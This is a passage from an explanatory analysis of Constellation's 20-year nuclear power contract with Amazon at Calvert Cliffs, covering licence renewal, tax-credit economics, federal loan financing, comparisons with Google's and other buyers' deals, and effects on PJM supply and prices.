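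Constellation may borrow part of the money from the federal government, which has conditionally offered to lend the company up to $5 billion for its reactors in three states, according to World Nuclear News' *US government loan to support Constellation uprates* (2026).

### Renewing the licences

Calvert Cliffs' licences expire on 31 July 2034 for Unit 1 and 13 August 2036 for Unit 2. US reactors start with 40-year licences, and owners can apply to renew them for up to 20 years at a time. In March 2000 Calvert Cliffs became the first US plant to receive a renewal. It now needs a second, which the NRC calls a subsequent licence renewal, to extend the units' operation from 60 to 80 years.

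The uprates make little sense without longer licences. If Constellation finished Unit 1 in 2030 and Unit 2 in 2031, the new capacity would run for only four or five years under the present ones.

A second renewal is mainly a review of how the plant is ageing. Constellation can replace pumps and turbines, but replacing a reactor vessel is impractical, and decades of neutrons from the core make its steel more brittle. Concrete and electrical cables also deteriorate. Constellation has to show that it will find and manage this damage. NRC staff compare its programmes with standard guidance the agency issued in 2017 and also prepare an environmental review. An uprate generally exposes the vessel to more neutrons, so Constellation will have to include the higher output in its calculations.

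After the owner submits an application, NRC staff take about a month to check that it is complete, and the public then has 60 days to request a hearing. In 2024 the agency allowed 18 months for a decision without a hearing and 30 months with one, according to the NRC's *Constellation Energy Generation, LLC; Calvert Cliffs Nuclear Power Plant* (2024). Nuclear News' *NRC accepts Ginna SLR application as Constellation seeks 20-year extension* (2026) reports that the agency now aims to decide within 12 months of accepting an application.

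Calvert Cliffs can keep operating after its licences expire if the NRC is still reviewing its renewal application, provided Constellation files a sufficient application on time. NRC rules normally set the deadline at five years before a licence expires, but in November 2024 the agency granted Constellation's request to shorten it to three. The company therefore has until 31 July 2031 to apply for Unit 1 and until 13 August 2033 for Unit 2. The NRC reasoned that three years was enough time for a review and a hearing. It had originally chosen five mainly to match the deadline for submitting plans to dismantle a plant.

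Constellation had not applied for a second licence renewal at Calvert Cliffs by July 2026, when the only second renewals awaiting a decision were for Ginna, Nine Mile Point Unit 1 and Cooper. The NRC's *Status of Subsequent License Renewal Applications*, updated in May 2026, lists five future applications from Constellation for unnamed plants. The company plans to file one in early 2027, two in the first half of 2030 and two in 2034. The 2034 dates are too late for Calvert Cliffs, and the 2027 date better suits Constellation's Quad Cities plant in Illinois, whose licences expire in 2032. The first half of 2030 is therefore the most likely time for a Calvert Cliffs application, unless the Amazon contract has led Constellation to move faster.

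If Constellation files in early 2030 and the review takes 12 months, the NRC would decide in 2031, after Constellation had spent much of the money for the uprates. Constellation could avoid this by applying earlier, which the rules allow, so a filing before 2030 would be a good sign that the project is on track.

The NRC is likely to approve the second renewal, as it has not refused one. By May 2026 it had granted second renewals to 12 plants with 23 reactors, and it approved Hatch in Georgia soon afterwards.

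| Plant | Application received | Renewed licence issued | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey Point | January 2018 | December 2019 | 22 |
| Peach Bottom | July 2018 | March 2020 | 20 |
| Surry | October 2018 | May 2021 | 31 |
| North Anna | August 2020 | August 2024 | 48 |
| Point Beach | November 2020 | September 2025 | 58 |
| Oconee | June 2021 | March 2025 | 46 |
| St. Lucie | August 2021 | April 2026 | 57 |
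| Monticello | January 2023 | December 2024 | 24 |
| Summer | August 2023 | June 2025 | 22 |
| Browns Ferry | January 2024 | December 2025 | 23 |
| Dresden | April 2024 | December 2025 | 20 |
| Robinson | April 2025 | April 2026 | 13 |

A February 2022 ruling by the NRC's commissioners delayed the four reviews that lasted more than three years, those for North Anna, Point Beach, Oconee and St. Lucie. The commissioners ruled that the general environmental study their staff had been relying on did not cover second renewals. Turkey Point and Peach Bottom already had their renewals, but the commissioners restored those plants' earlier expiry dates until the staff could redo the work. In August 2024 the NRC issued a new study that covers one second renewal per plant, so Calvert Cliffs should not run into the same problem.

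The perfect record slightly overstates the odds, because owners apply only after years of preparation and usually don't apply for plants they expect to close. Still, Constellation has recent experience from Dresden, and St. Lucie, a plant of similar design, is again an encouraging match because it has been through both an extended uprate and a second renewal.

A renewed licence allows an owner to keep running a plant but doesn't require it. Exelon closed Three Mile Island Unit 1 in 2019 because it was losing money, even though its licence ran until 2034. For Calvert Cliffs, whether the plant will be profitable in the 2040s is probably more uncertain than whether the NRC will approve renewal.

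### The possible new reactors

Relicensing and uprates were part of a much larger proposal that Constellation (2025) made to Maryland in November 2025. The company offered up to 5,800 MW of projects, including up to 800 MW of batteries and more than 700 MW of gas-fired generation. About 4,000 MW was nuclear. Almost half of that was the existing plant, which Constellation counted because it would otherwise close. Uprates would add 190 MW, and new reactors at Calvert Cliffs would supply the remaining 2,000 MW.

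Constellation said only that it "will explore" building new power plants at the site. It has not announced a design, a cost or a date. In the Amazon announcement, the company said the contract would help it "make progress toward the development of new clean energy power plants at the site", which is somewhat more positive but still not a commitment. Amazon's 690 MW includes none of their output.

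Constellation also made its wider proposal conditional on "clear direction and enabling legislation" from the state. Dominguez said the company would bear all the risk of cost overruns and delays on its Maryland investments. That risk is much greater for a new reactor than for an uprate.

An earlier plan to expand Calvert Cliffs failed. In the late 2000s, Constellation's predecessor and the French company EDF sought a licence for a third reactor of about 1,600 MW. The predecessor pulled out in 2010 over the cost of a federal loan guarantee, leaving EDF as the sole owner. US law bars foreign control of reactors, so an NRC licensing board ruled the project ineligible for a licence in 2012. The developers formally withdrew the application in 2015.

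## What the contract may be worth and how the work is funded

Amazon's price is undisclosed, but other contracts give some idea of it. Constellation values its 10-year contract with the General Services Administration at $840 million for more than 1 million MWh a year, so the federal agencies pay at most $84 per MWh. This retail price probably includes capacity and other charges that a supplier passes on to its customers.

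Amazon's contract at Susquehanna is worth $18 billion over 17 years. If Amazon took the full 1,920 MW every hour from the first day, it would receive about 286 million MWh at an average of $63 each. Deliveries may not reach that level until 2032, so the real average must be higher, probably between $70 and $80.

A price of about $75 per MWh at Calvert Cliffs would fit both contracts and is a convenient assumption for estimating the deal's value. Amazon may well be paying more, because Constellation plans to add 190 MW there, while Talen has not committed to adding any capacity at Susquehanna.

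### The tax credit that sets the floor

Analysts usually judge a nuclear contract's price by how far it exceeds the income that the nuclear production tax credit already protects. Congress created the credit in 2022 to help existing reactors stay open when power prices are low. The credit shrinks as a plant's revenue rises, eventually falling to zero.

According to PolicyRisk's *§45U Zero-emission Nuclear Power Production Credit*, a summary of the law, the basic credit is 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $3 per MWh. From this the owner subtracts 16% of any revenue above $25 per MWh. Owners who meet federal wage rules for work at the plant get five times the result:

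credit per MWh = 5 × [$3 − 16% × (revenue per MWh − $25)]

The credit cannot exceed $15 or fall below zero.

Both dollar amounts rise with inflation. The adjustment factor for 2025 was 1.0242, according to Holland & Knight's *IRS Releases 2025 Inflation Adjustments for Sections 45U, 45V and 45Z* (2025). That turns $25 into $25.61, which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) rounds to $26. It turns $3 into $3.07, but the IRS rounds this amount to the nearest 50 cents, so it stays at $3. The formula for 2025 therefore simplifies to

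credit per MWh = $15 − 80% × (revenue per MWh − $26),

which reaches zero at $44.75. The 2026 figures should be the same. The $26 would become $27 only if prices had risen by 6% between 2023 and 2025, and they rose by about 5%.

The table shows how the credit works for an owner who pays 25% tax on income. It leaves out the cost of running the plant, which is the same in every row.

| Revenue per MWh | Credit | Revenue after tax, plus credit |
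|---|---|---|
| $20 | $15.00 | $30.00 |
| $26 | $15.00 | $34.50 |
| $35 | $7.80 | $34.05 |
| $44.75 | $0 | $33.56 |
| $60 | $0 | $45.00 |

At prices between $26 and $44.75, the owner has almost nothing to gain from a higher price, because each extra dollar of revenue adds 75 cents after tax but reduces the credit by 80 cents. Below $26, the credit is already at its maximum, so the owner's income falls with the price.

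This is why analysts treat the price at which the credit runs out, currently $44.75 per MWh, as the floor. A contract at $40 would add nothing to the income the owner could already expect, while one at $75 would add about $30 per MWh. Measuring the premium from the floor also makes it easy to add a new contract to a forecast that already assumes floor-level income.

The floor will rise unevenly because of the rounding. The $3 becomes $3.50 once prices are about 8.3% above their 2023 level, which should happen in 2027 or 2028 at recent rates of inflation. The maximum credit then rises to $17.50, and the credit would run out at about $48.90.

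### Goldman Sachs's estimate

Goldman Sachs's estimate starts from a rule of thumb that Constellation gives investors. Under that rule, a 1,000 MW contract priced $20 to $50 per MWh above the floor adds $125 million to $325 million a year to the company's free cash flow before growth. Free cash flow before growth is the cash left after running and maintaining the business but before spending on expansion. Scaled to 690 MW, the range is about $86 million to $224 million a year.

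A calculation from the contract's yearly output, about 5.74 million MWh at a 95% capacity factor, can give nearly the same result. A 25% tax rate is a reasonable estimate of the 21% federal rate plus state taxes.

| | $20 premium | $50 premium |
|---|---|---|
| Extra revenue a year | $115 million | $287 million |
| After 25% tax | $86 million | $215 million |
| Scaled from Constellation's figures | $86 million | $224 million |

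The $9 million gap at the upper end could come from rounding or from a slightly lower tax rate. With the floor at $44.75, the range corresponds to contract prices of about $65 to $95 per MWh. At $75, the contract would add about $130 million a year after tax.

The upper figure of $224 million a year may not cover the $3 billion that Constellation plans to invest. At a 7% discount rate, receiving that amount for 20 years is worth about $2.4 billion today, and receiving the lower figure of $86 million a year is worth about $0.9 billion. The estimate leaves out several of the project's costs and benefits, and it was not meant to show whether the whole project is profitable.

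### Why scaling by size can mislead

The rule of thumb suits a reactor that already exists and would earn the floor price without a contract, as is the case for 500 MW of Amazon's purchase. The other 190 MW would earn nothing without the uprates, so all its revenue is new, not just the part above the floor price. At $75 per MWh, this new capacity would bring in about $119 million a year, but only $48 million of that would be included in a calculation based on the premium.

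Constellation also has to pay for the new capacity, and free cash flow *before growth* excludes that spending. Suppose the uprates and related replacements cost $2.2 billion, roughly what remains of the $3 billion after relicensing and routine outage work. Repaying that sum over 20 years at 6% interest would take $192 million a year. This is $73 million more than the new capacity would bring in at $75 per MWh, even before fuel costs.

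The uprates could still make financial sense. Some of the $2.2 billion would also extend the life of the 1,290 MW Amazon isn't buying. The uprates may qualify for a separate federal tax credit worth 30% of the investment in new emissions-free capacity, which would reduce the annual repayments to about $134 million. Amazon may be paying enough for the existing 500 MW to cover part of the expansion's cost. If so, a single price for the whole 690 MW is a poor guide to the cost of new nuclear capacity.

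Another problem is that the credit applies only to tax years that begin before 2033. It would be available for four years of Amazon's 20-year purchase if the purchase started in January 2029, and for none if it started in 2033. Congress could extend the credit, but Constellation cannot count on that when it decides what to spend.

The 2029 to 2032 start dates of Constellation's other recent contracts are little help in judging the overlap, because they need not apply to Amazon's contract. Constellation signed contracts for 920 MW in the second quarter of 2026. About 890 MW of that was existing output, and the other 30 MW was the uprate for Walmart, according to Nuclear News. Amazon's contract includes 190 MW of new capacity, so it cannot have been among those contracts in its present form.

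Without the credit, the contract is worth more to Constellation if prices fall. If the plant could earn only $30 per MWh from the market in 2035, Amazon's $75 would add $45 per MWh, rather than the $30 premium over today's floor. But if the plant could earn $85, the contract would cost Constellation $10 per MWh, or about $57 million a year.

The floor may be a poor benchmark even before the credit expires, because the plant could earn more than that at market prices. PJM's capacity auction for the year starting in June 2027 set a price of about $333 per megawatt-day, or roughly $14 per MWh for a reactor that runs nearly all the time. If energy sold for an average of $45 per MWh, the plant would earn $59 per MWh in total and receive no credit. A contract at $75 per MWh for both energy and capacity would then add only $16 per MWh, or about $69 million a year after tax. That is around half the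 apparent gain over the floor.

Constellation's rule of thumb is therefore reasonable for estimating how the contract changes a forecast that assumes floor-level income, but less useful for estimating how much better off Constellation is for having signed.

### How the contract helps pay for the work

In November 2025, Constellation proposed its longer-term nuclear projects to Maryland, including the relicensing of Calvert Cliffs, and said they could go ahead "with customer support". Amazon is now providing some of that support. World Nuclear News quotes Constellation as saying that Amazon's commitment helps with relicensing and makes the uprate possible.

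A long contract can make an investment easier to finance even if it does not raise the average price the plant receives. Lenders want repayment in bad years as well as average ones, so they base loan amounts on a cautious revenue forecast.

A contract can let a plant borrow more even if it doesn't raise the expected price of its power. Suppose the market price over 20 years is equally likely to average $45 or $105 per MWh, so the expected price is $75. US reactors cost roughly $30 per MWh to run. A cautious lender would plan for the $45 price, which leaves $15 per MWh to repay debt. On 5.74 million MWh a year, that comes to $86 million, enough to repay about $1 billion over 20 years at 6%. A contract at $75 would leave $45 per MWh, or $258 million a year, enough to repay about $3 billion.

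These figures somewhat overstate the effect. They leave out taxes and treat all 690 MW as available from the start, and a lender would want a margin for outages and cost overruns. Constellation can also borrow against its whole business rather than a single plant, so the contract matters mostly because it makes the board more willing to approve the project, and because stable income helps protect the company's credit rating and keep its interest costs down.

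Constellation will probably spend most of the money before 2032, while the tax credit still protects it from very low prices, but it will need to recover the money largely after the credit ends. Amazon's contract covers years in which Constellation would otherwise have no such protection. Amazon is also one of the strongest borrowers in the country, which makes it more likely to keep paying for the full 20 years.

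The contract helps less if the work costs too much. A lender would check whether Amazon shares the cost of overruns before treating the revenue as safe.

### What Amazon gains and risks

Amazon gets a more predictable cost for about 5.7 million MWh a year. At a fixed price of $75 per MWh, it would save $115 million in a year when the same products cost $95 on the market, and overpay by the same amount in a year when they cost $55. Those sums are large, but Amazon spends more than $100 billion a year on capital projects, and a gigawatt of data centres for AI costs tens of billions of dollars to build and equip. Amazon can therefore absorb overpaying for electricity more easily than leaving its computers idle.

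The contract protects Amazon from some of the price increases that could follow if demand in PJM grows faster than supply. Amazon is one of the companies driving that demand, so the contract partly protects it from the effects of its own growth. It doesn't guarantee power at Amazon's sites.

How the price changes over time could matter as much as the starting price. If inflation averaged 2.5%, a fixed price of $75 would be worth about $46 in today's money after 20 years. If the price instead rose by 2.5% a year, Amazon would be paying about $123 by then. A fixed price puts the risk of inflation on Constellation, whose wages and fuel costs will rise. Sellers often ask for annual increases for this reason, but the companies have not disclosed whether this contract includes them.

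Amazon also risks buying more power in PJM than it needs. Its demand there could fall short if AI becomes much less profitable, chips become much more efficient, or the company builds its data centres in other regions. Amazon could probably sell the surplus or settle the difference in cash, but only at the market price. Demand from other technology companies might be weak at the same time for the same reasons, so Amazon could have the most power to sell when prices are low.

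### The federal loan

A federal loan could cover part of the cost until Amazon starts paying. The US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces $5 Billion Loan to Boost Nuclear Power* (27 October 2026) describes a conditional commitment to lend up to $5 billion for uprates and modernisation at Constellation's plants.

The commitment covers Calvert Cliffs, Limerick in Pennsylvania, and six plants in Illinois: Braidwood, Byron, Clinton, Dresden, LaSalle and Quad Cities. Constellation expects the work at all eight to add nearly 1,100 MW. The commitment also includes an option to finance uprates at the company's other plants later.

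The department's Office of Energy Dominance Financing would provide the support. The office usually guarantees loans from the Federal Financing Bank, a government lender that the Treasury oversees. "Loan" and "loan guarantee" can therefore describe the same arrangement, in which the government both lends the money and bears the loss if the borrower defaults.

Neither the department nor Constellation has said how much of the $5 billion loan is for Calvert Cliffs. The plant accounts for about 17% of the planned new capacity, so it would receive about $0.9 billion if Constellation divided the loan in proportion to capacity. According to World Nuclear News, the agreements with Amazon and Google together support more than $7 billion of investment, including $3 billion for Calvert Cliffs. Dividing the loan in proportion to that spending would give the plant up to about $2.1 billion.

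The office can finance up to 80% of the eligible cost of uprates. For Calvert Cliffs, that would be up to $2.4 billion if all $3 billion were eligible, though routine maintenance and relicensing may not be.

Cheaper borrowing could make a noticeable difference. On a $2 billion loan, an interest rate one percentage point lower saves about $20 million in the first year, or nearly $13 for each of the 1.58 million MWh the new capacity would produce annually. The saving shrinks as Constellation repays the loan, and its size depends on the rate private lenders would offer. Constellation can already borrow on good terms, so it has less to gain from federal support than a financially weaker company would.

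Constellation must still meet technical, legal, environmental and financial conditions before the US Department of Energy signs the final documents and pays out the loan. Constellation has also said that the loan commitment is not a final decision to proceed with any particular uprate. It could therefore get the loan and still reduce or cancel the work at one of the eight plants, although the Amazon contract makes that unlikely at Calvert Cliffs.

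Constellation has completed this process before. In November 2025, the department finalised a loan of up to $1 billion for the restart of Three Mile Island Unit 1, whose output Microsoft had already agreed to buy. At Calvert Cliffs, too, the long-term customer comes before the federal money.

The department is encouraging such combinations. In March 2026 it launched a programme to add 5 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2029 through uprates, restarts and longer operating lives. It said the programme would help plant owners reach agreements with large electricity users. The Calvert Cliffs uprates would come too late for that target. The department says it has identified projects for 94% of the 5 gigawatts, but much work remains between identifying a project and getting power from it.

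If the federal loan goes through, the government could provide much of the upfront money, and Constellation would repay it partly from Amazon's payments. Amazon would still provide much of the revenue, but taxpayers would bear some of the risk that Constellation could not repay its debt. The loan therefore complicates Constellation's account of who is paying. When the company announced the contract, Dominguez presented it as an example of private investment in critical infrastructure.

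### Constellation's November 2026 results

Constellation reported its third-quarter results on 9 November. Dominguez described a type of contract that combines output from existing reactors with extra capacity from batteries, other power plants or demand response, in which customers agree to use less electricity at busy times. Martucci (2026), in *Constellation pursues hybrid capacity contracts alongside nuclear uprates*, quotes him calling this "a new way to pair the existing fleet with incremental capacity".

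The Amazon contract combines existing output with new output from uprates to the reactors. Uprates are slow, and a plant can accommodate only a limited number. A new customer for the remaining 1,290 MW at Calvert Cliffs would get only existing output unless Constellation added another kind of capacity. Batteries are an obvious choice, because a developer can often install them within a year or two of receiving permission to connect to the grid, and Constellation had already proposed up to 800 MW of them in Maryland.

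A 190 MW uprate would add that output around the clock, however, while a battery of the same size could supply it for only a few hours at a time. The battery could help cover a data centre's share of peak demand, but Constellation would still need other power plants to charge it, and some of the stored energy would be lost.

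## How the deal compares with Google's

Google agreed to buy about five times as much power from Constellation as Amazon did. The companies announced the deal on 6 October 2026, six days after Amazon's. Google will buy 890 MW for 20 years from uprates to 11 reactors, and another 2,700 MW for 15 years from Constellation's existing plants. Under a separate five-year agreement, Constellation will use Google's AI tools in its operations.

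### Google's three agreements

The 890 MW is all new capacity. It will come from six plants in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, where Constellation will invest more than $4.3 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026). The average gain is 81 MW per reactor, less than the 95 MW Constellation plans for each unit at Calvert Cliffs.

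Just over half of the new capacity is in Illinois. *Roundup* (Miller, 2026) quotes a Crain's report that Constellation will spend $2 billion to add 450 MW at Braidwood, Byron, LaSalle and Quad Cities. The Salem plant in New Jersey will gain about 97 MW, according to *Google, Constellation strike 20-year nuclear power deal* (Knapp, 2026). That leaves 343 MW for Pennsylvania, almost certainly at Limerick. The Limerick figure is supported by the total for the eight plants eligible for the conditional federal loan, whose uprates would add up to about 1,040 MW, close to the 1.1 GW in *DOE Offers Constellation Up to $5B Loan* (Patel, 2026).

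The Salem figure is harder to interpret, because Constellation owns 43% of the plant and PSEG owns the rest. If the 97 MW is Constellation's share, the whole plant would gain about 226 MW. If it is the whole plant's gain, Constellation would own about 42 MW of it, and Google would need PSEG's share or more power from the other sites to reach 890 MW.

Constellation is investing the $4.3 billion for the upgrades, and Google's main contribution is a promise to buy the output. In a post on Google's blog, *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants*, Corio (2026) calls Google an "anchor customer" that gives Constellation long-term revenue certainty. Amazon has the same role at Calvert Cliffs. Some press accounts describe Google as paying for the upgrades directly. The Crain's report describes it as "bankrolling" them, and Knapp writes that it will "help finance" them.

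Google's 2,700 MW agreement is larger, but no particular plant has to supply the power, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Google enters massive 3.6-GW power deal with Constellation Energy* (2026). Some of Google's electricity could therefore come from Constellation's gas-fired plants, whereas Amazon's 500 MW of existing output will come from Calvert Cliffs. Google could still claim emissions-free power if its agreement included environmental attributes from Constellation's reactors, but the companies' descriptions of the agreement do not mention any.

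Under the technology agreement, Constellation becomes Google's customer and will use Google Cloud and Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI platform for businesses, to plan uprates, manage construction and improve plant output. Corio describes the tools as "agentic", meaning they can carry out a series of steps with limited supervision. They could help Constellation's engineers prepare the long technical documents that an uprate requires. They are less likely to speed up installation, because much of it has to wait for refuelling outages.

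Constellation has agreed to buy technology from Google but has announced no similar purchase from Amazon, which also sells cloud computing and AI services. Constellation's payments to Google offset part of what Google pays for power. Without the value of the technology agreement, the size of that offset is unclear.

Google and Constellation will also study opportunities for new clean generation, storage and demand response, starting with PJM. This plan does not commit either company to build any projects.

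### The two deals side by side

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 30 September 2026 | 6 October 2026 |
| Length | 20 years | 20 years for 890 MW; 15 years for 2,700 MW |
| New capacity | 190 MW | 890 MW |
| Existing output | 500 MW | 2,700 MW |
| Total | 690 MW | 3,590 MW |
| Sites | Two reactors at Calvert Cliffs, Maryland | Uprates to 11 reactors at six plants in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey; no specific plants for the 2,700 MW |
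| Constellation's investment | About $3 billion across the plant | More than $4.3 billion for the uprates |
| First new capacity | 2030 | 2028 |
| Last new capacity | 2032 | Before the end of 2032 |
| Form of supply | PPA for one plant's output, with a related retail supply agreement | PPA for the uprates' output, with a separate energy supply agreement |
| Main undisclosed terms | Price, start date, retail volume | Prices, start date of the 2,700 MW, value of the technology agreement |

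Google is buying 5.2 times as much power as Amazon in total, and 4.7 times as much new capacity. The headline figures differ by much less. Google's, usually given as 890 MW, is only about 29% larger than Amazon's 690 MW because it covers only new power, while Amazon's includes both new and existing power.

The roughly 890 MW of existing output that Nuclear News reported in Constellation's second-quarter contracts has nothing to do with the Google uprates.

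New capacity makes up about 28% of Amazon's total and 25% of Google's, but Google's share is larger when the length of each agreement is included. If all the power flowed for the full terms at a 95% capacity factor, Amazon would receive about 115 million MWh and Google about 485 million. New capacity would supply 28% of Amazon's energy and 31% of Google's, because Google's purchase of existing output ends five years sooner. Amazon's share would be lower if its 20 years began before the uprates were ready. For example, it would be about 24% if the term began in 2028 and all the new capacity arrived in 2031.

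These percentages also depend on Google's 2,700 MW being comparable to Amazon's 500 MW. Google's figure may be more like Amazon's retail supply agreement, whose volume Constellation has not published. If that agreement supplied 500 MW beyond the PPA, new capacity would be only 16% of Amazon's total purchase. The safest conclusion is that both companies are buying mostly existing power and that roughly a quarter of the disclosed total comes from uprates.

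### When the new power arrives

Google should receive its first new power in 2028, two years before Amazon. The first uprate may be small, but Corio's post suggests that much of the rest will follow quickly. She expects Google's agreements to provide nearly a quarter of the federal goal of 5 GW of extra nuclear capacity by the end of the decade, or a little under 1,250 MW. Google's other two projects of this kind are the restart of the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, which is over 600 MW, and about 96 MW of uprates in Georgia. Even if both finish in time, Constellation would have to supply roughly 500 MW to meet her estimate. More than half of Google's 890 MW would then be running by about the time Amazon gets its first new capacity.

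Google is also less exposed to a delay at any one reactor. An average reactor accounts for 81 of its 890 MW, or 9%, while each Calvert Cliffs unit accounts for half of Amazon's new capacity. But Google's total depends on 11 separate installations, and at least one is likely to run late.

Work under the two deals could conflict. Together they require Constellation and its partners to upgrade 13 reactors in about five years, mostly during the spring and autumn refuelling seasons. Several of the projects may rely on the same specialist contractors and suppliers of turbines and transformers. Constellation has not said which customer's work would come first in a shortage.

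### Investment per kilowatt

Dividing Constellation's planned investment by the new capacity seems to make Amazon's uprates far more expensive:

- Calvert Cliffs: $3 billion ÷ 190,000 kW ≈ $15,800 per kilowatt
- Google's uprates: $4.3 billion ÷ 890,000 kW ≈ $4,800 per kilowatt

The first figure is more than three times the second, but the $3 billion pays for much more than adding 190 MW. Mirza (2026), in *Amazon, Constellation sign 20-year PPA to expand Maryland nuclear plant*, says the companies are backing "improvements and renovations" across the 1,790 MW plant. Constellation's upgrade programme at Calvert Cliffs already included pumps, motors, valves and control rod systems in 2025. Much of that equipment would need work even if the plant's output stayed the same.

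The plants' licences help explain the difference. Constellation is preparing Calvert Cliffs to run for another 20 years while it plans the uprates. Most of the reactors in Google's deal are licensed into the 2040s. They will also need renewals to supply Google for the full 20 years, but Constellation can postpone much of that spending. The exceptions are Quad Cities, whose licences expire in 2032, and Salem, whose licences expire in 2036 and 2040.

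The table shows how much the result depends on which costs are included. The Braidwood and Byron row uses Constellation's plan to replace the main turbines at both plants, which Business Wire reported in 2023.

| Spending | New capacity | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Illinois uprates, $2 billion | 450 MW | $4,400 |
| Google's other uprates, about $2.3 billion | 440 MW | $5,200 |
| Braidwood and Byron in 2023, $800 million | 135 MW | $5,900 |
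| Calvert Cliffs without estimated relicensing and routine outage work, $2.2 billion | 190 MW | $11,600 |
| Calvert Cliffs, all $3 billion | 190 MW | $15,800 |

The rough estimate of $2.2 billion still includes the cost of large components that the plant would have to replace anyway. An uprate of 190 MW would cost about $0.9 billion at the average cost of Google's uprates, or $1.1 billion at the 2023 cost for Braidwood and Byron. If either figure is roughly right, the uprates account for only about a third of the investment at Calvert Cliffs.

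The uprates at Calvert Cliffs could still cost more than Google's. The plant is the only one in Constellation's fleet with Combustion Engineering reactors, so the company can spread the engineering cost over only two units. Braidwood and Byron have four nearly identical reactors between them, so the company can repeat the same work and perhaps order equipment in bulk. An extended uprate also costs more than a turbine replacement that leaves the reactor's heat output unchanged.

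Google's figure may be too low as well. Constellation planned the 135 MW uprates at Braidwood and Byron more than three years before the Google deal and expected extra output there as early as 2026. It is unclear whether Google's 450 MW in Illinois includes them. If it does, and the $4.3 billion of "new investment" leaves out the original $800 million, the total cost of Google's 890 MW would be about $5.1 billion, or $5,700 per kilowatt.

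Neither calculation gives the price of the electricity. Constellation will recover its costs over many years and from several customers, including whoever buys the rest of Calvert Cliffs' output. A low construction cost would give Google a reason to expect a good price, but Constellation could keep the saving if other buyers were willing to pay more.

### Constellation's contracts with Microsoft, Meta and Walmart

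Google's purchase is the largest any of these customers has made from Constellation. It is also larger than Amazon's contract with Talen for up to 1,920 MW. Amazon's and Google's contracts with Constellation differ much less in their share of new power than Constellation's other contracts do.

| Buyer | Total | New or restored capacity | Share | Source of that capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | about 835 MW | about 835 MW | 100% | Restart of Three Mile Island Unit 1 |
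| Amazon | 690 MW | 190 MW | 28% | Uprates at Calvert Cliffs |
| Google | 3,590 MW | 890 MW | 25% | Uprates at six plants |
| Walmart | 176 MW | 30 MW | 17% | Uprate at Dresden |
| Meta | 1,121 MW | 30 MW | 3% | Uprates at Clinton |

Constellation has renamed the site it is restarting for Microsoft the Crane Clean Energy Center. By November 2025 it had filled more than 80% of the jobs there, according to its announcement of federal support for the restart (Constellation, 2025). A restart can add a lot of capacity at once, but very few closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart. Uprates add less at each site, but Constellation can repeat them across its fleet.

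Meta's contract is less similar to Amazon's than its size suggests. *Constellation and Meta PPA*, an analysis by the law firm Foley & Lardner, explains that Meta is buying the Clinton plant's clean-energy attributes, not the electricity itself. Constellation can therefore sell the electricity to someone else, and the purchase does not protect Meta from high power prices.

The arrangement makes more sense as a replacement for Clinton's state subsidy. Illinois had been subsidising the plant through zero-emission credits for each MWh of emissions-free electricity it produced. Meta's payments replace those credits when the state programme ends, according to World Nuclear News' *Meta, Constellation sign 20-year clean power deal*. Clinton's capacity was 1,092 MW before the uprates, so Meta is buying the clean-energy attributes of nearly the whole plant.

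Clinton also shows that the share of new capacity is an incomplete measure of these contracts. Constellation's chief executive, Joe Dominguez, said Meta had asked why "such a valuable plant" would close, Utility Dive reported. If Meta's money keeps Clinton open, the contract preserves over 1,000 MW while adding only 30. Amazon's purchase could have a similar effect at Calvert Cliffs, but that depends on whether Constellation would have found another buyer or renewed the licences without one. This is much harder to establish than the size of an uprate.

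Walmart's contract is the closest to Amazon's in form, though only about a quarter of the size. It combines existing output with an uprate at a single plant, but its terms are five years shorter. Walmart is unusual among these buyers because it doesn't need the power mainly for data centres. According to Nuclear News, the power is primarily for a high-tech distribution centre in Illinois.

Before the autumn of 2026, Constellation had tied only 60 MW of uprates to its contracts with Meta and Walmart. Amazon and Google raised that total by 1,080 MW within a week. Constellation had already proposed the work at Calvert Cliffs and some of the work in Illinois, so part of the increase comes from customers signing up for existing plans. The new deals also leave Constellation with far more construction to finish by 2032 than its earlier contracts required.

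## Effects on supply, bills and emissions in the PJM region

If Amazon opens data centres that draw a steady 690 MW from PJM's grid, other plants would have to supply all of it until Constellation completes the uprates at Calvert Cliffs. The uprates would add 190 MW, leaving other plants to supply the remaining 500 MW.

The gap between the data centres' demand and the new supply is slightly larger over a full year, because the data centres run constantly while the reactors sometimes shut down. The data centres would use about 6.0 million MWh a year. At a 95% capacity factor, the uprates would supply about 1.6 million MWh, so other plants would have to supply about 4.5 million MWh, or 510 MW on average. While one reactor is refuelling, half of the new capacity is offline and the gap grows to 595 MW.

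Amazon's purchase of 500 MW of existing output does nothing to close this gap, because the plant was already producing that power and other customers were using it.

The example assumes that the contract caused Amazon to build the data centres and that Calvert Cliffs would have kept running without the contract. Changing either assumption can reverse the result. The table shows how much more or less other plants would have to produce with the contract than without it.

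| | Plant would have kept running | Plant would have closed in 2034 and 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| The contract brings 690 MW of new demand | 500 MW more | 1,290 MW less |
| The demand would have come anyway | 190 MW less | 1,980 MW less |

The right-hand column applies after August 2036, when both licences would have expired. In the two years before that, only Unit 1 would have closed, and the figures would be 395 MW less and 1,085 MW less.

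Most of Amazon's demand would probably have existed without the contract. The contract doesn't provide land, building permits or a grid connection, which often delay data centres, and some of the Amazon operations in PJM that need power already exist. If so, the contract gives the region 190 MW it would otherwise lack, unless another buyer would have paid for the same uprates. Constellation might have found one quickly, since Google signed its own agreements within a week of Amazon's announcement.

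It is unclear whether Calvert Cliffs would have closed without the contract. At recent market prices the plant earns far more than it costs to run, which gives Constellation a good reason to renew the licences even without Amazon. But the company has to decide before it knows what power will cost in the 2040s, and the federal tax credit that protects it from low prices ends after 2032. Some of the plant's continued output can therefore be attributed to the contract, but probably not all 1,980 MW.

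### How new demand raises prices

PJM accepts the cheapest offers first, so extra demand means running more expensive plants. Suppose customers are using 100,000 MW and the last plant PJM needs has offered power at $50 per MWh. If data centres add 500 MW of demand and PJM needs a plant that offered $51, everyone buying at the market price pays $51. The data centres pay $25,500 for their own power that hour, while the other customers pay an extra $100,000 between them. In mild weather many plants make similar offers and the price may barely move. On a hot afternoon it can rise by much more than a dollar.

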